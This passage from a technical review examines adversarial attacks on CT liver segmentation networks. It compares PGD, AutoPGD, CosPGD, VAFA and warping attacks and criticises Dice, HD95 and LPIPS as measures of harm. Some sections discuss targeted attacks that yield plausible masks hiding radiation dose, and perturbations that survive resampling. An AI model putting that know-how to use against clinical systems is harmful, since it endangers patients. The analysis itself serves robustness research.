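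The second score, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), measures how far apart the two images' feature maps are in a network trained on photographs. The weights in this distance were fitted to people's judgements about which of two distorted photographs looks more like the original. LPIPS is normally a distance, but Hanif and colleagues report it so that higher means more similar, apparently out of 100.

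In their results, the LPIPS score is only loosely related to the loss of segmentation accuracy. For a UNETR network on abdominal CT, random noise with a standard deviation of 4 steps scored 97.7, while PGD with a budget of 4 steps scored 98.9. The mean Dice score over 14 classes, including the background, was 0.743 on unaltered scans, 0.742 with the noise and 0.627 with PGD. Some difference in LPIPS is expected, because the noise changes many voxels by more than 4 steps, while PGD changes none by more than 4.

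The same random noise had an LPIPS score of 97.7 in the UNETR experiment and 93.3 in the UNETR++ experiment, although both used the same dataset. At twice the strength, the scores were 91.1 and 78.2. Random noise doesn't depend on the network under attack, so the gap probably comes from differences in how the two systems prepare or crop the scans. If so, LPIPS scores from different studies can't be compared directly.

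Even a consistent LPIPS score would be weak evidence of whether radiologists would notice a change. LPIPS is based on the judgements of people who compared photographs, whereas radiologists read grey cross-sections in an adjustable window. Those people could also see the original image, which a radiologist reading an altered scan cannot. Not having the original could make a change harder to notice than the score suggests, but training in anatomy and scanner artefacts could make it easier. Malik and colleagues nevertheless suggest that VAFA's LPIPS scores leave room to make it stronger, which treats the score as if it were a measured limit of human vision.

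A direct test would mix altered and unaltered scans, let radiologists set their own windows, and ask them to pick out the altered ones. If they did no better than guessing, the changes would be invisible under those conditions. Chen and colleagues instead infer that their changes are hard to notice because they are smooth and small on average. But in explaining why the attack works, they write that the brightness changes introduce "shadows and artefacts". A radiologist may well recognise a shadow, even if it looks like an ordinary scanner fault.

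### Smooth changes and moved anatomy

VAFA describes each block of the scan as a sum of waves and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of some step. The largest step allowed is q_max, and there is no separate limit on the change to each voxel. Rounding to a multiple of q moves a value by at most q/2, so with q_max = 20 no wave's strength changes by more than 10. If the attack uses the standard form of the transform, which preserves the sum of squares, the root-mean-square change over the voxels can't exceed 10 either. On a scale where 0 to 255 spans 425 HU, this ceiling is about 17 HU, and for q_max = 30 it is about 25 HU. The actual changes are probably smaller on average, but a single voxel can exceed the ceiling.

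Malik and colleagues filtered VAFA's perturbations by frequency and found that the low frequencies, which make up the slowly varying part of the perturbation, accounted for most of the fall in Dice scores. In *On Frequency Domain Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation*, Hanif, Naseer and colleagues (2025) describe a later attack that targets low, middle and high frequencies. They also claim that it preserves perceptual quality.

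Gradual shading is hard to see because it creates no edges, but it is easier to measure than fine grain. Radiologists often average the HU values inside a small circle, for instance to help tell a cyst from a tumour. If 400 pixels each have 10 HU of independent noise, their average has an error of 0.5 HU, so a smooth shift of 10 HU would stand out. Fine positive and negative changes would largely cancel. The radiologist would still need to know what the average should have been, which varies a good deal between livers. nnU-Net's standard deviation of 39 HU includes tumours and noise as well as differences between patients.

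Warping the anatomy moves the liver's true edge, and Chen and colleagues do not say whether they moved the expert's outline to match. If they scored the new mask against the old outline, even a perfect network would lose points, though probably not many. For a round cross-section of 150 square centimetres, a sideways shift of 3 mm lowers the Dice score by about 0.03. In one of their tests, warping alone reduced the liver's Dice score from 0.947 to 0.751, and the edge would have to shift about 2 cm to explain that whole drop. A real liver is less round and would lose somewhat more per millimetre, but a shift large enough to account for the drop should still be easy to see.

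### Whether the changes survive in a stored scan

CT files normally store whole HU values. Rounding changes a voxel's value by at most 0.5 HU, so it hardly affects a perturbation of 6.7 or 13.3 HU. It erases a perturbation only if every change is below 0.5 HU, a budget of about 0.3/255 on a 425 HU range. But if Daza and colleagues' budgets are fractions of a standard deviation, 5/255 is only 0.8 HU, and rounding could alter the pattern noticeably.

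Resampling can do more harm to fine patterns. *Parameter-Efficient 3D Segmentation of Liver and Liver tumors* describes converting scans with slices 0.7 to 5 mm thick to 1.5 mm cubic voxels. The software calculates each new voxel as a weighted average of the eight old voxels around it. At a point midway between all eight, changes of ±13.3 HU with independent signs average to a typical size of 13.3 / √8, or 4.7 HU. Resampling leaves a smooth change almost intact. A weighted average also has a simple derivative with respect to each original voxel, so an attacker who knows the resampling method can include it in the calculation and choose a pattern that survives.

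Clipping is harder to get around. With an input range of -150 to 250 HU, air around the patient and in the bowel enters the network as 0. An attack on the network's input with a budget of 8/255 can raise those voxels to 0.031, or about -137 HU. Producing that input from a stored scan would require raising air from -1000 HU by more than 860 HU, which anyone who opened the lung window would see. An attacker who changes the file by at most 12.5 HU can affect the input only through soft tissue, fat and other voxels within the input range.

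## How damage to a liver mask is measured

Researchers who attack a liver network compare the mask it produces under attack with an expert's outline, usually by the Dice score and a distance between the two surfaces. They then average these scores over scans, and often over organs, to describe how well the attack worked. Any of these steps can hide an error that would matter to a patient.

People choose scores partly out of habit. In *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) asked the organisers of 138 image analysis competitions to justify their choice of scores, and the organisers of 24% of the competitions had based it on common practice.

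### Distance between the outlines

To calculate HD95, software takes each point on the surface of the network's mask, A, and finds the distance to the nearest point on the surface of the expert's mask, B. It then does the same from B to A. The largest of all these distances is the Hausdorff distance. HD95 is their 95th percentile, so it ignores the largest 5%:

HD95 = 95th percentile of all the distances d(a, B) and d(b, A)

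Here d(a, B) is the distance from a point a on the network's surface to the nearest point on the expert's, and d(b, A) is the distance from a point b on the expert's surface to the nearest point on the network's. *A Comprehensive Survey of Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) uses this definition.

*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing scores, recommends using a percentile when researchers want to disregard outliers, because one pixel that an annotator marked by mistake can otherwise dominate the result. This makes sense in an ordinary test, but a percentile could miss the damage from an attack, since that damage may itself be the outlier.

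Suppose a network outlines a 1,500 ml liver perfectly but also marks a 10 ml island of bowel 100 mm away. The Dice score is 2 × 1,500 / (1,500 + 1,510), or 0.997. If both regions are spheres, their surface areas are proportional to their volumes to the power 2/3, which gives 131.0 for the liver and 4.6 for the island, so the island is 3.4% of the predicted surface. Because this is less than 5%, HD95 is 0, while the plain Hausdorff distance is at least 100 mm. A real liver has more surface than a sphere of the same volume, so the island's share would be smaller.

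Keeping only the largest connected piece of the mask, as Daza and colleagues did with organ masks for the Medical Segmentation Decathlon's test server, would delete the island. But the island would remain if a thin bridge of voxels connected it to the liver, and if an attack splits the liver's mask into pieces, this step also deletes correctly labeled liver.

HD95 also depends on the software that calculates it. Podobnik and Vrtovec (2024) compared 11 open-source tools in *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation*. MONAI, a widely used medical imaging library, calculates the 95th percentile separately in each direction and reports the larger value. MedPy pools the distances from both directions before taking the percentile, as in the formula above, and Plastimatch reports the average of the two separate percentiles.

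If the island grows to 30 ml, it makes up 6.9% of the predicted surface but 3.6% of the two surfaces combined. MONAI's method then gives an HD95 of about 100 mm, MedPy's gives 0 mm and Plastimatch's about 50 mm. Differences this large also occur in practice. *MeshMetrics* (2025) describes a comparison of five tools in which HD95 values differed by more than 100 mm, and adds that researchers often don't name the tool they used.

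If an attack erases the liver completely, HD95 can't be computed, because an empty mask has no surface to measure from. Podobnik and Vrtovec list this case among the main sources of disagreement between tools. If the software skips such scans, the average HD95 leaves out the worst failures. If it assigns them a fixed penalty, the average depends heavily on the size of that penalty. The Dice score can still be computed for an empty mask, and is 0.

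### Volume error

Volume error is the difference between the predicted and true volumes, divided by the true volume:

volume error = (predicted volume - true volume) / true volume

The 10 ml island adds only 0.7% to the measured liver volume. Larger errors can cancel out. A mask that misses 150 ml on one side of a 1,500 ml liver and includes 150 ml of stomach on the other has a volume error of zero, although its Dice score is 0.90.

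A modest error for the whole liver can be a serious one for the future liver remnant. Suppose the whole liver is 1,500 ml, the true remnant is 400 ml, and the mask wrongly adds 100 ml of stomach to the remnant. The measured volume of the whole liver is then only 6.7% too high, but that of the remnant is 25% too high. The surgeon might therefore remove more liver than the patient can spare. Daza and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Malik and colleagues don't report volume errors in their attack studies.

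### Averages over scans and organs

Malik and colleagues compare attacks by the mean fall in Dice, which they call ASR-D, and the mean rise in HD95, which they call ASR-H:

ASR-D = average over scans of |Dice before attack - Dice after attack|

ASR-H = average over scans of |HD95 after attack - HD95 before attack|

ASR stands for "attack success rate", although neither number is a rate. The vertical bars make every difference positive, so an improved mask counts as damage. But the published results include negative values, such as -0.63 for the HD95 of a UNETR network under random noise. An average of absolute values can't be negative, so Malik and colleagues probably averaged the signed differences, which would let improvements on some scans offset damage on others.

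A mean also doesn't show how the damage is spread across scans. The mean Dice score can fall by 0.04 because every scan lost 0.04, or because one scan in 20 lost 0.80 and the rest lost nothing. The second case is much more dangerous for the patient affected.

Average Dice and average HD95 can also rank attacks differently. On the BTCV scans, VAFA lowered Dice more than PGD did (56 points versus 41) but raised HD95 less (65 versus 75).

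Averaging over organs dilutes the result further. The BTCV scans have labels for 13 organs, so if the liver's Dice score falls by 40 points and the other organs are unaffected, the mean falls by only 3 points. The same damage would lower the mean by 10 points on AbdomenCT-1K, another public collection, which has labels for four organs. The BTCV mean could also fall by 40 points with the liver undamaged, if the other twelve organs lost about 43 points each. A mean over organs is therefore weak evidence about the liver without a separate liver score.

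### When an attack counts as a success

Because no mask is exactly right, researchers must choose a cut-off for a successful attack. Daza and colleagues count an attack as successful when the Dice score drops below half the network's average on unaltered scans for the same task. If that average is 0.96, the cut-off is 0.48.

This rule is very demanding for a liver. An attack that only removes tissue from a 1,500 ml mask would have to remove just over 1,000 ml to succeed. A mask that omits 900 ml still scores 0.57, so the attack would count as a failure, although nobody could safely plan treatment with the result. The rule can also count an attack as successful when the network's mask for the unaltered scan already scored below the cut-off. That should be rare for whole livers and more common for small tumours, which networks often miss even without an attack.

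Chen and colleagues required a smaller fall, counting an attack as successful if it cut an organ's Dice score by at least 30%. For the liver, this meant a fall from 0.947 to 0.663 or below. One setting of their attack lowered the liver's average score to 0.595, which is a success under their rule. It would not be one under the rule used by Daza and colleagues, which requires the score to halve, in this case to 0.474. Success rates from studies with different rules can't be compared.

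Daza and colleagues also run four attacks on each scan and keep the lowest score. Suppose one attack leaves two scans with Dice scores of 0.2 and 0.9, and another leaves them with 0.9 and 0.2. Each attack averages 0.55, but keeping the lowest score for each scan gives an average of 0.2. This better measures the damage from an attacker who can try several methods and use whichever works.

### What a wrong mask does to the dose

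In radiotherapy, planning software uses the mask to calculate the liver's radiation dose in gray (Gy). The numbers in the following example are invented.

A 1,500 ml liver receives a mean dose of 15 Gy. The 300 ml closest to the tumour averages 35 Gy, and the network's mask leaves out exactly this part. The mean dose in the remaining 1,200 ml is

(1,500 × 15 - 300 × 35) / 1,200 = 10 Gy

The software therefore reports 10 Gy instead of 15 Gy, while the mask's Dice score is still 0.89. If the clinic's limit were 13 Gy, a plan that exceeds the limit would appear to meet it.

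If the mask instead leaves out a different 300 ml, far from the beams, that averages 2 Gy, the Dice score is still 0.89 and the volume error is still -20%, but the reported mean dose is 18.25 Gy, which is too high. If the missing part averaged 15 Gy, the reported mean would be correct. Because the Dice score depends only on how much tissue the mask gets wrong, masks with the same score can have different dose errors, depending on where that tissue is.

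HD95 adds some information about the shape of the error. For a spherical liver, HD95 by MONAI's method is about 34 mm if the missing 300 ml is a slice off one side, but about 5 mm if the same volume is missing because the mask is about 5 mm too small all the way round. But HD95 is the same whichever side the slice comes from, so it can't show whether the missing liver lies in the path of the beams.

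An incomplete liver mask may affect radiation treatment as well as make a report misleading. Planning software often uses the outlines of healthy organs to determine where to direct the radiation. It doesn't limit the dose to a piece of liver that is missing from the mask, so the new plan could give that piece a higher dose than it would with a complete mask.

*How smart is artificial intelligence in organs delineation*, which tests a commercial contouring tool, warns that inconsistent manual contours can distort the estimated dose to healthy organs. *Conditional organs-of-interest segmentation with plausible inter-fraction variation simulation* evaluates contours of the liver and other organs for pancreatic radiotherapy. Its network had a mean Dice score of 0.88 and a mean HD95 of 10.5 mm. The researchers also used eight treatment plans to measure errors in the dose to the most heavily irradiated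 0.1 cubic centimetres of each organ and in the dose that half of the organ receives or exceeds. Two oncology consultants separately rated the contours and timed their corrections.

Measuring dose separately is sensible, but it doesn't show how closely Dice and dose error are related. That would require scoring many imperfect liver masks for Dice and calculating the dose from each under a realistic plan. Even a close relationship might not hold under attack. Ordinary errors occur where the anatomy is hard to segment, and some of them will be in places that receive little radiation, whereas an attacker could try to put the error where the dose is highest.

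### When the attacker chooses the mask

To do that, an attacker would need a targeted attack. Metzen (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, computed perturbations that made a network return a fixed target segmentation, even though a single perturbation has to suit thousands of output pixels at once. Each perturbation worked on many images.

Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) applied the idea to medical images in *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation*. They attacked two U-Nets, one that outlined skin lesions and one that outlined the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The target for each image was an expert's mask from another image chosen at random, so it had a realistic shape but was wrong for the patient.

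Their simplest method changes the image in small steps to raise the network's score for the wanted label at every pixel. It performed poorly, producing masks whose overlap with the target (the area the two masks share divided by the area they cover together) was 47% for the eye images and 43% for the skin images. One weakness is that pixels that already have the wanted label still influence every step.

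Their improved version, the adaptive segmentation mask attack, ignores those pixels:

new image = old image + α × (slope of the wanted scores, summed over pixels that still have the wrong label)

As the mask approaches the target, fewer pixels contribute to the sum, so the attack increases the step size α to keep making progress. Overlap with the target rose to 97% for the eye images and 89% for the skin images, equivalent to Dice scores of about 0.98 and 0.94. The total change to the image fell by roughly half for the eye images and two-thirds for the skin images.

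Ozbulak and colleagues describe the changes as mostly invisible, but they limited the overall size of the change rather than the change to each pixel. The largest pixel change in each image averaged 0.17 for the eye images and 0.16 for the skin images, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is more than five times the per-pixel limit of 8/255 common in CT studies. On a CT input range 400 HU wide, 0.17 would be 68 HU. The experiment shows that a U-Net can be made to produce a chosen mask, but not that this is possible within the limit common in CT studies.

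*Target attack on biomedical image segmentation model* describes a later method that also produced high overlap between a U-Net's output and masks chosen by the attacker, on the same kinds of skin and eye images.

The target outline doesn't have to be anatomically possible. In 2021, researchers made networks outline the heart on chest X-rays in the shape of a heart symbol. This didn't seem to need stronger noise than an untargeted attack by the same method. They also tried to shrink and enlarge the outlines of three chest structures. Enlarging an outline was harder when the brightness and texture of the added area didn't suit the structure, and some changes failed when they conflicted with what the network had learned about which structures lie next to each other.

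On CT, extending a liver mask into the lung might therefore be difficult, because the lung is far darker. Extending it into the spleen or the muscle of the abdominal wall would probably be easier, because their brightness is closer to the liver's. We can't infer from X-rays how easily an attacker could remove a chosen part of the liver from the mask, where the tissue looks like the liver the network was trained to recognize.

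Networks trained on ordinary photographs have a similar weakness. *Attack-SAM* (2023) reports attacks on the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network that outlines whatever object a user points to. The attacks could erase a mask or enlarge it until it covered the whole image.

### Shattered livers and plausible ones

Daza and colleagues show an attack on nnU-Net that left the liver mask "shattered" and made the tumour disappear from it. A planner will almost certainly reject such a mask and draw the liver by hand, which takes extra time but shouldn't harm the patient. The mask in the dose example is more dangerous because it has a smooth edge and a believable shape, and it produces an acceptable dose.

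In *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks Against Segmentation Models*, Chen (2022) notes that attacks on other kinds of images also often damage the output so badly that they are easy to spot. Chen's attacks instead change only chosen labels, for example to make an object disappear into its surroundings or appear in a different place. Ozbulak and colleagues similarly used real masks because an unrealistic shape would reveal the tampering.

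The usual measures can therefore rate a more dangerous mask as less damaged. A fragmented mask with a Dice score of 0.3 counts as a successful attack, but the mask that hides 5 Gy of dose has a score of 0.89 and doesn't come close to meeting either criterion for success.

Errors in a plausible mask can still be caught. The missing 300 ml of liver is visible on the scan, outside the outline, and an attentive planner scrolling through the slices should notice it. A 5 mm error in the edge at a critical location would be easier to overlook. Shattered masks can also be harmful if software calculates a volume from them and nobody looks at the outline.

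No published experiment appears to have made a liver CT network produce a plausible outline chosen in advance. The attack by Chen and colleagues uses abdominal CT, but it does not target a particular organ or shape, and it warps the image as well as changing its brightness. The skin and eye results make a targeted liver attack credible, since those networks were also U-Nets that separated one structure from its background. But a 3D liver is a harder target, because at a slice thickness of 1 mm the false edge would have to look right on well over a hundred neighbouring slices, and the perturbation would have to stay within a much smaller limit per voxel.

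Anyone who attacks a network to make it produce a chosen target mask should also report how closely the network's original mask matched that target. A perfect mask of a 1,500 ml liver already has a Dice score of 0.89 against a target that omits 300 ml of it, so a high score after the attack would be weak evidence that the attack worked. The share of those 300 ml that the attack removed would be more informative.

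## How far segmentation falls when the attacker knows the network

An attacker who has a copy of the network can repeatedly adjust a change to the scan after checking its effect on the mask. Such attacks do much more damage than a single FGSM step. Chen and colleagues, who scored the liver separately, cut a U-Net's liver Dice score from 0.947 to 0.058 at their strongest setting. Most other studies give only a mean over several organs. In the largest of them, by Malik and colleagues, many-step attacks cut that mean by 30% to 82% on abdominal CT.

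### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is FGSM in small steps, with a check on the budget after each one. The attacker starts from the original scan, or from a random point within the budget, and repeats three operations:

1. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel of the current image.
2. Move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
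3. Bring any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the budget.

In symbols, with x_k for the image after k steps:

x_(k+1) = clip_ε( x_k + α · sign(∇x C(f(x_k), y)) )

Suppose the budget is 0.01 and each step is 0.004. A pixel whose slope stays positive moves to +0.004, then +0.008, then +0.012, which the clipping cuts back to +0.01. If another pixel's slope turns negative after two steps, that pixel moves back from +0.008 to +0.004. FGSM would have moved it to +0.01, because FGSM computes the slopes only once.

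Hanif and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD on abdominal CT scans, changing each voxel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. This lowered the mean Dice score of a UNETR network from 0.743 to 0.508, while FGSM lowered it to 0.539. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8 changes the scan by the same root-mean-square amount as FGSM but lowered the score only to 0.739.

In one of their results, PGD unexpectedly did less damage than FGSM. With a budget of 4, a UNETR++ network scored 0.775 after PGD's 20 small steps and 0.731 after FGSM's single large one. PGD could have matched FGSM by taking a full-sized first step and keeping the best image it found, so the step size was probably a poor choice. A network's score under one attack is only an upper limit on its worst-case score, because a better attack could push it lower.

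### Adaptive step sizes

Croce and Hein designed AutoPGD in 2020 to avoid guessing the step size. It begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to carry a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. Each move combines 75% of the newly computed step with 25% of the previous move, which reduces zigzagging. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, AutoPGD halves the step size and resumes from the best image it has found.

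Daza and colleagues compared PGD and AutoPGD on their own network, ROG, after training it on unaltered images. They averaged the results over the ten tasks of the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, which include MRI as well as CT, and plotted the Dice score against the perturbation budget. The area under that curve was 0.48 for PGD and 0.30 for AutoPGD. They conclude that earlier studies had probably underestimated how vulnerable medical segmentation networks are.

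However, both attacks ran for only five steps. With a step size of ε/10, PGD would use just half the perturbation budget in that time, while AutoPGD can use all of it on the first step. Some of the gap may therefore come from PGD's small steps rather than from AutoPGD's ability to adapt.

Daza and colleagues also tried the FAB attack, which treats the network as linear near the image and searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. FAB works on classifiers, but it failed to find adversarial images here. They suspect that a linear approximation doesn't suit a network with a separate decision at every voxel.

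### Pixels that are already wrong

Plain PGD can also be inefficient against a segmentation network, because it gives more weight to liver pixels it has already removed from the mask than to those still in it. The cross-entropy gradient with respect to a liver pixel's logit has size 1 - p, where p is the predicted probability of liver. This is 0.1 for a pixel still in the mask at p = 0.9, and 0.9, or nine times as large, for a pixel already removed at p = 0.1.

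Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper proposed CosPGD in 2023 to correct this. It multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the network's probabilities and the correct label. For a liver pixel in a network with two classes, this weight is

weight = p / √(p² + (1 - p)²)

The weight is 0.99 at p = 0.9 and 0.11 at p = 0.1. Multiplying it by the slopes above gives about 0.1 in both cases, so the two pixels now have equal influence. The influence peaks at 0.35 when p = 0.5, so CosPGD concentrates on undecided pixels. It does not increase the influence of a confident pixel deep inside the liver, which is still only 0.01 at p = 0.99.

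Malik and colleagues adapted CosPGD to 3D scans and found almost no benefit over PGD. Across six networks, PGD lowered the mean Dice score by an average of 0.413 on BTCV and 0.479 on AbdomenCT-1K, while CosPGD lowered it by 0.413 and 0.471.

The loss they used probably explains this. Their attacks try to lower the Dice score itself, calculated from probabilities:

soft Dice = 2Σp_i y_i / (Σp_i + Σy_i)

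Every liver voxel's probability has the same effect on the fraction in the Dice loss, and that probability, p, changes with the voxel's score at a rate of p(1 - p). The rate is 0.09 at both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, so plain PGD with a Dice loss does not favour voxels the network already misclassifies. CosPGD corrects that bias in cross-entropy attacks, but these attacks hardly had it.

Researchers still disagree about how best to weight the pixel gradients in an attack. SegPGD (2022) starts with the pixels that the network still classifies correctly and gradually gives more weight to the misclassified ones. *TsallisPGD* (2026) proposes another adaptive weighting.

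### Altering frequencies instead of voxels

VAFA, the attack by Hanif and colleagues, resembles the way a JPEG file compresses a photograph, except that the attacker chooses what the compression throws away. It has five steps:

1. Split the scan into cubic blocks.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform to each block. This describes the block as a sum of waves, from slow changes across the whole block to alternation between neighbouring voxels, with one number for the strength of each wave.
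3. Divide each strength by its own coarseness value q, round to a whole number, and multiply by q again.
4. Reverse the transform and put the blocks back together.
5. Run the network on the result, and adjust every q to damage the mask more while keeping structural similarity (SSIM) high.

If q is 20, a wave of strength 37 becomes 40, because 37/20 rounds to 2 and 2 × 20 is 40, while a wave of strength 8 disappears, because 8/20 rounds to 0. If q is 1, both keep their values. The attack starts with every q at 1 and raises or lowers each one by 1 at every step, up to the limit q_max. Ordinary rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the attack would have no useful gradient. The software therefore uses a smooth approximation of rounding.

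With q_max = 30, VAFA reduced UNETR's mean Dice score from 0.743 to 0.298 and UNETR++'s from 0.847 to 0.393. PGD with a budget of 8 reduced them to 0.508 and 0.671. The comparison isn't fair because VAFA, unlike PGD, doesn't limit how much each voxel can change.

Larger blocks made the attack much stronger. With q_max = 20, UNETR scored 0.635 with blocks 4 voxels wide, 0.562 at 8 voxels, 0.324 at 32 and 0.281 at 96. Larger blocks contain longer waves. The longest wave in an 8-voxel block repeats every 16 voxels, while the longest in a 32-voxel block repeats every 64, which is closer to the size of an organ. Treating the scan as separate slices weakened the attack, leaving UNETR at 0.617 instead of 0.525.

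The published settings don't fully explain the results. If q starts at 1 and changes by 1 at each step, it can't exceed 21 after 20 steps, so limits of 20 and 30 should give almost the same score. Malik and colleagues found this for the U-Net on AbdomenCT-1K, which scored 0.210 and 0.209, but on BTCV the same limits gave 0.561 and 0.195. Some other setting, perhaps the block size, may have differed between the two BTCV runs.

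### Six networks under the same attacks

Malik and colleagues attacked two convolutional networks (U-Net and SegResNet), two that use transformers (UNETR and SwinUNETR) and two based on Mamba (UMamba-B and UMamba-E). Mamba is a newer design that, like a transformer, can relate distant parts of an image, but the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the image's size. They trained each network from scratch on BTCV, AbdomenCT-1K, ACDC (heart MRI scans) and Hecktor (head and neck tumour scans).

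The table gives their results for AbdomenCT-1K, with a budget of 8/255 for FGSM, PGD and CosPGD, and q_max = 30 for VAFA. The first column of numbers gives the mean Dice score across organs on unaltered scans, and the other columns give the drop from that score, all in points.

| Network | Unaltered | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | CosPGD | VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 76.8 | 0.7 | 29.9 | 47.7 | 46.0 | 55.9 |
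| SegResNet | 80.9 | 3.3 | 30.2 | 63.5 | 62.0 | 63.2 |
| UNETR | 71.4 | 0.2 | 22.9 | 26.5 | 26.7 | 49.0 |
| SwinUNETR | 79.3 | 0.4 | 25.9 | 32.4 | 32.5 | 53.9 |
| UMamba-B | 81.1 | 1.8 | 29.7 | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.1 |
| UMamba-E | 78.1 | 1.8 | 29.2 | 54.5 | 53.1 | 64.2 |

With the perturbation budget halved to 4/255, PGD still lowered the U-Net's mean score by 31.7 points, about two-thirds of the drop at 8/255.

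We can't recover the liver's score from these means, but we can sometimes calculate the highest it could have been. After VAFA, the U-Net's mean was 20.9 points, or 0.209. If that mean covers only the four labelled organs, their scores add up to 0.84, so the liver averaged at most 0.84 even if the other three scored zero. The same calculation gives a maximum of 0.60 for UMamba-B. After PGD, the U-Net's four scores add up to 1.17, which is compatible with an unaffected liver segmentation.

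The networks were also fairly weak on unaltered scans. If the U-Net scored 0.95 on the liver, as is common elsewhere, it averaged only 0.71 on the other three organs.

#### Which design is most vulnerable

SegResNet lost an average of 47.0 points across the four attacks and four datasets, more than any other network, although the study's abstract calls the Mamba networks the most vulnerable. UMamba-B lost 43.8 points, U-Net 42.5, UMamba-E 42.4, SwinUNETR 36.5 and UNETR 34.2. SegResNet also had the largest average loss on the two abdominal CT datasets alone, at 52.6 points.

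But averaging over attacks makes little sense when the attacker can choose the best one. On AbdomenCT-1K, the strongest attack on each network lowered the score by 66.1 points for UMamba-B, 64.2 for UMamba-E and 63.5 for SegResNet, which fits the abstract better than the averages do. The six networks' mean scores fell to between 0.14 and 0.25, which would be too low for clinical use.

The transformers' apparent robustness also depends on the attack. On CT, UNETR lost 26.5 points under PGD but 49.0 under VAFA, and on the heart MRI scans it lost 54.1 under PGD. PGD may not have found effective perturbations for the transformers on CT, in which case a better-tuned attack would narrow the gap. Nobody appears to have tested this by running AutoPGD on the same six networks.

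*Benchmarking the Robustness of Segmentation Methods* found the reverse ranking, with convolutional networks resisting attack better than TransUNet and the Segment Anything Model, which both use transformers. Choosing a transformer for its robustness would therefore be premature.

VAFA isn't always the strongest attack either. On the heart scans it lowered the six networks' scores by 33.0 points on average, compared with 61.5 for PGD. On Hecktor the average drops were 26.7 points for VAFA and 38.9 for PGD.

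### Which frequencies do the damage

To find out which part of a perturbation was responsible, Malik and colleagues transformed it into waves, kept only a chosen range of them, and added the result back to the original scan:

filtered scan = x + IDCT(DCT(x' - x) · M)

Here x' is the attacked scan, DCT and IDCT are the cosine transform and its inverse, and M is 1 for the waves to keep and 0 for the others. For blocks 96 voxels wide, the researchers kept the slowest 8, 16 or 32 waves along each axis, a middle range (16 to 48) or a high range (16 to 96). The slowest 32 along each axis make up only 1/27 of all the waves, and each repeats at most about once every six voxels along any axis.

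The low frequencies in VAFA's perturbations caused most of the damage in all the networks. This was unexpected because studies of ordinary photographs had often attributed such damage to high frequencies. FGSM, PGD and CosPGD showed a similar but weaker pattern, and their high frequencies also noticeably lowered the scores on AbdomenCT-1K and the heart scans.

VAFA's design may partly explain this. Rounding to a multiple of q can never change a wave by more than the wave's own strength, so a weak wave can disappear or at most double. Slow waves are usually much stronger than fine ones in a CT scan, so VAFA can change them more. PGD has no such restriction, which would explain why its damage was less concentrated in the low frequencies. A cleaner test would give an attack the same perturbation budget in each frequency range and compare the damage.

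In 2025, Hanif and colleagues replaced VAFA's rounding with continuous changes to the frequencies. They report that the newer attack loses less of the scan's information, needs less computing and still fools the networks at a high rate.

### The liver on its own

Chen and colleagues published an older attack in 2019 that works on single slices, but they report a separate score for the liver. They used 150 abdominal CT scans, with 60 for training, 15 for validation and 75 for testing. They trained a standard U-Net and a second network to attack it. For each slice, the attacking network produces one map that shifts each pixel horizontally and vertically and another that changes the brightness smoothly. To keep the altered slices realistic, they trained a third network to distinguish them from real ones, and trained the attacking network to produce slices that the third network classifies as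 real.

The parameter ξ sets how different the new mask should be from the old one, as a target for the cross-entropy between the two masks inside the organs. If the software averages the cross-entropy over pixels, ξ = 1 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻¹, or 0.37, for the original label, and ξ = 2 to 0.14.

| ξ | Liver Dice | Mean Dice over four organs |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.947 | 0.911 |
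| 0.5 | 0.898 | 0.851 |
| 1.0 | 0.595 | 0.643 |
| 1.5 | 0.265 | 0.484 |
| 2.0 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| 2.5 | 0.092 | 0.282 |
| 3.0 | 0.058 | 0.268 |

At ξ = 2, the liver's Dice score was 0.112, the score a 1,500 ml liver would get if the mask covered only 89 ml of it. The liver lost 83.5 points, compared with an average of 55.6 across organs. The pancreas lost only 26.5, though the liver might be expected to hold up better because it is large and has a clear outline. If other attacks follow the same pattern, averages over several organs understate the damage to the liver, but a single study of one U-Net can't show whether they do.

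Warping and brightness changes together lowered the liver score by more than the sum of their separate effects. At ξ = 2, warping alone lowered it by 19.7 points and brightness changes alone by 44.7, a total of 64.4, while the two together lowered it by 83.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network tolerated warping because organs already vary in position between the training slices.

Lee, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Segmentation Model via Transformation of Feature Statistics*, changed the organ's texture but not its shape. They used a style-transfer network, which can give one image the texture of another. The network turns an image into feature maps, subtracts each map's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then gives the map a new mean and standard deviation. Lee and colleagues altered these statistics for the organ's features and turned the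 result back into a CT image.

Lee and colleagues compared their method with FGSM, the basic iterative method (PGD without the random start), and an attack designed for medical images that favours smoother changes. In blind tests, physicians found the new images more realistic than those from the other methods. This is better evidence of realism than a similarity score, but an image can look more realistic than a noisy FGSM image and still be distinguishable from a real scan. Some settings also made the scans darker or added white noise and blur. When altered scans were used as extra training data, a network's liver score on ordinary scans rose only from 0.937 to 0.938.

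### nnU-Net and newer systems

The evidence on nnU-Net's liver masks is mostly a few images, which show that an attack can break the masks but not how often. Daza and colleagues published these images in 2021, using AutoPGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255 (1.2 or 6.8 HU, depending on the scaling). The attacked masks were fragmented, and they included tissue outside the liver and missed tissue inside it. The fragments tended to end at strong edges in the scan, which Daza and colleagues think may reflect a bias from the training data or from the small convolutions.

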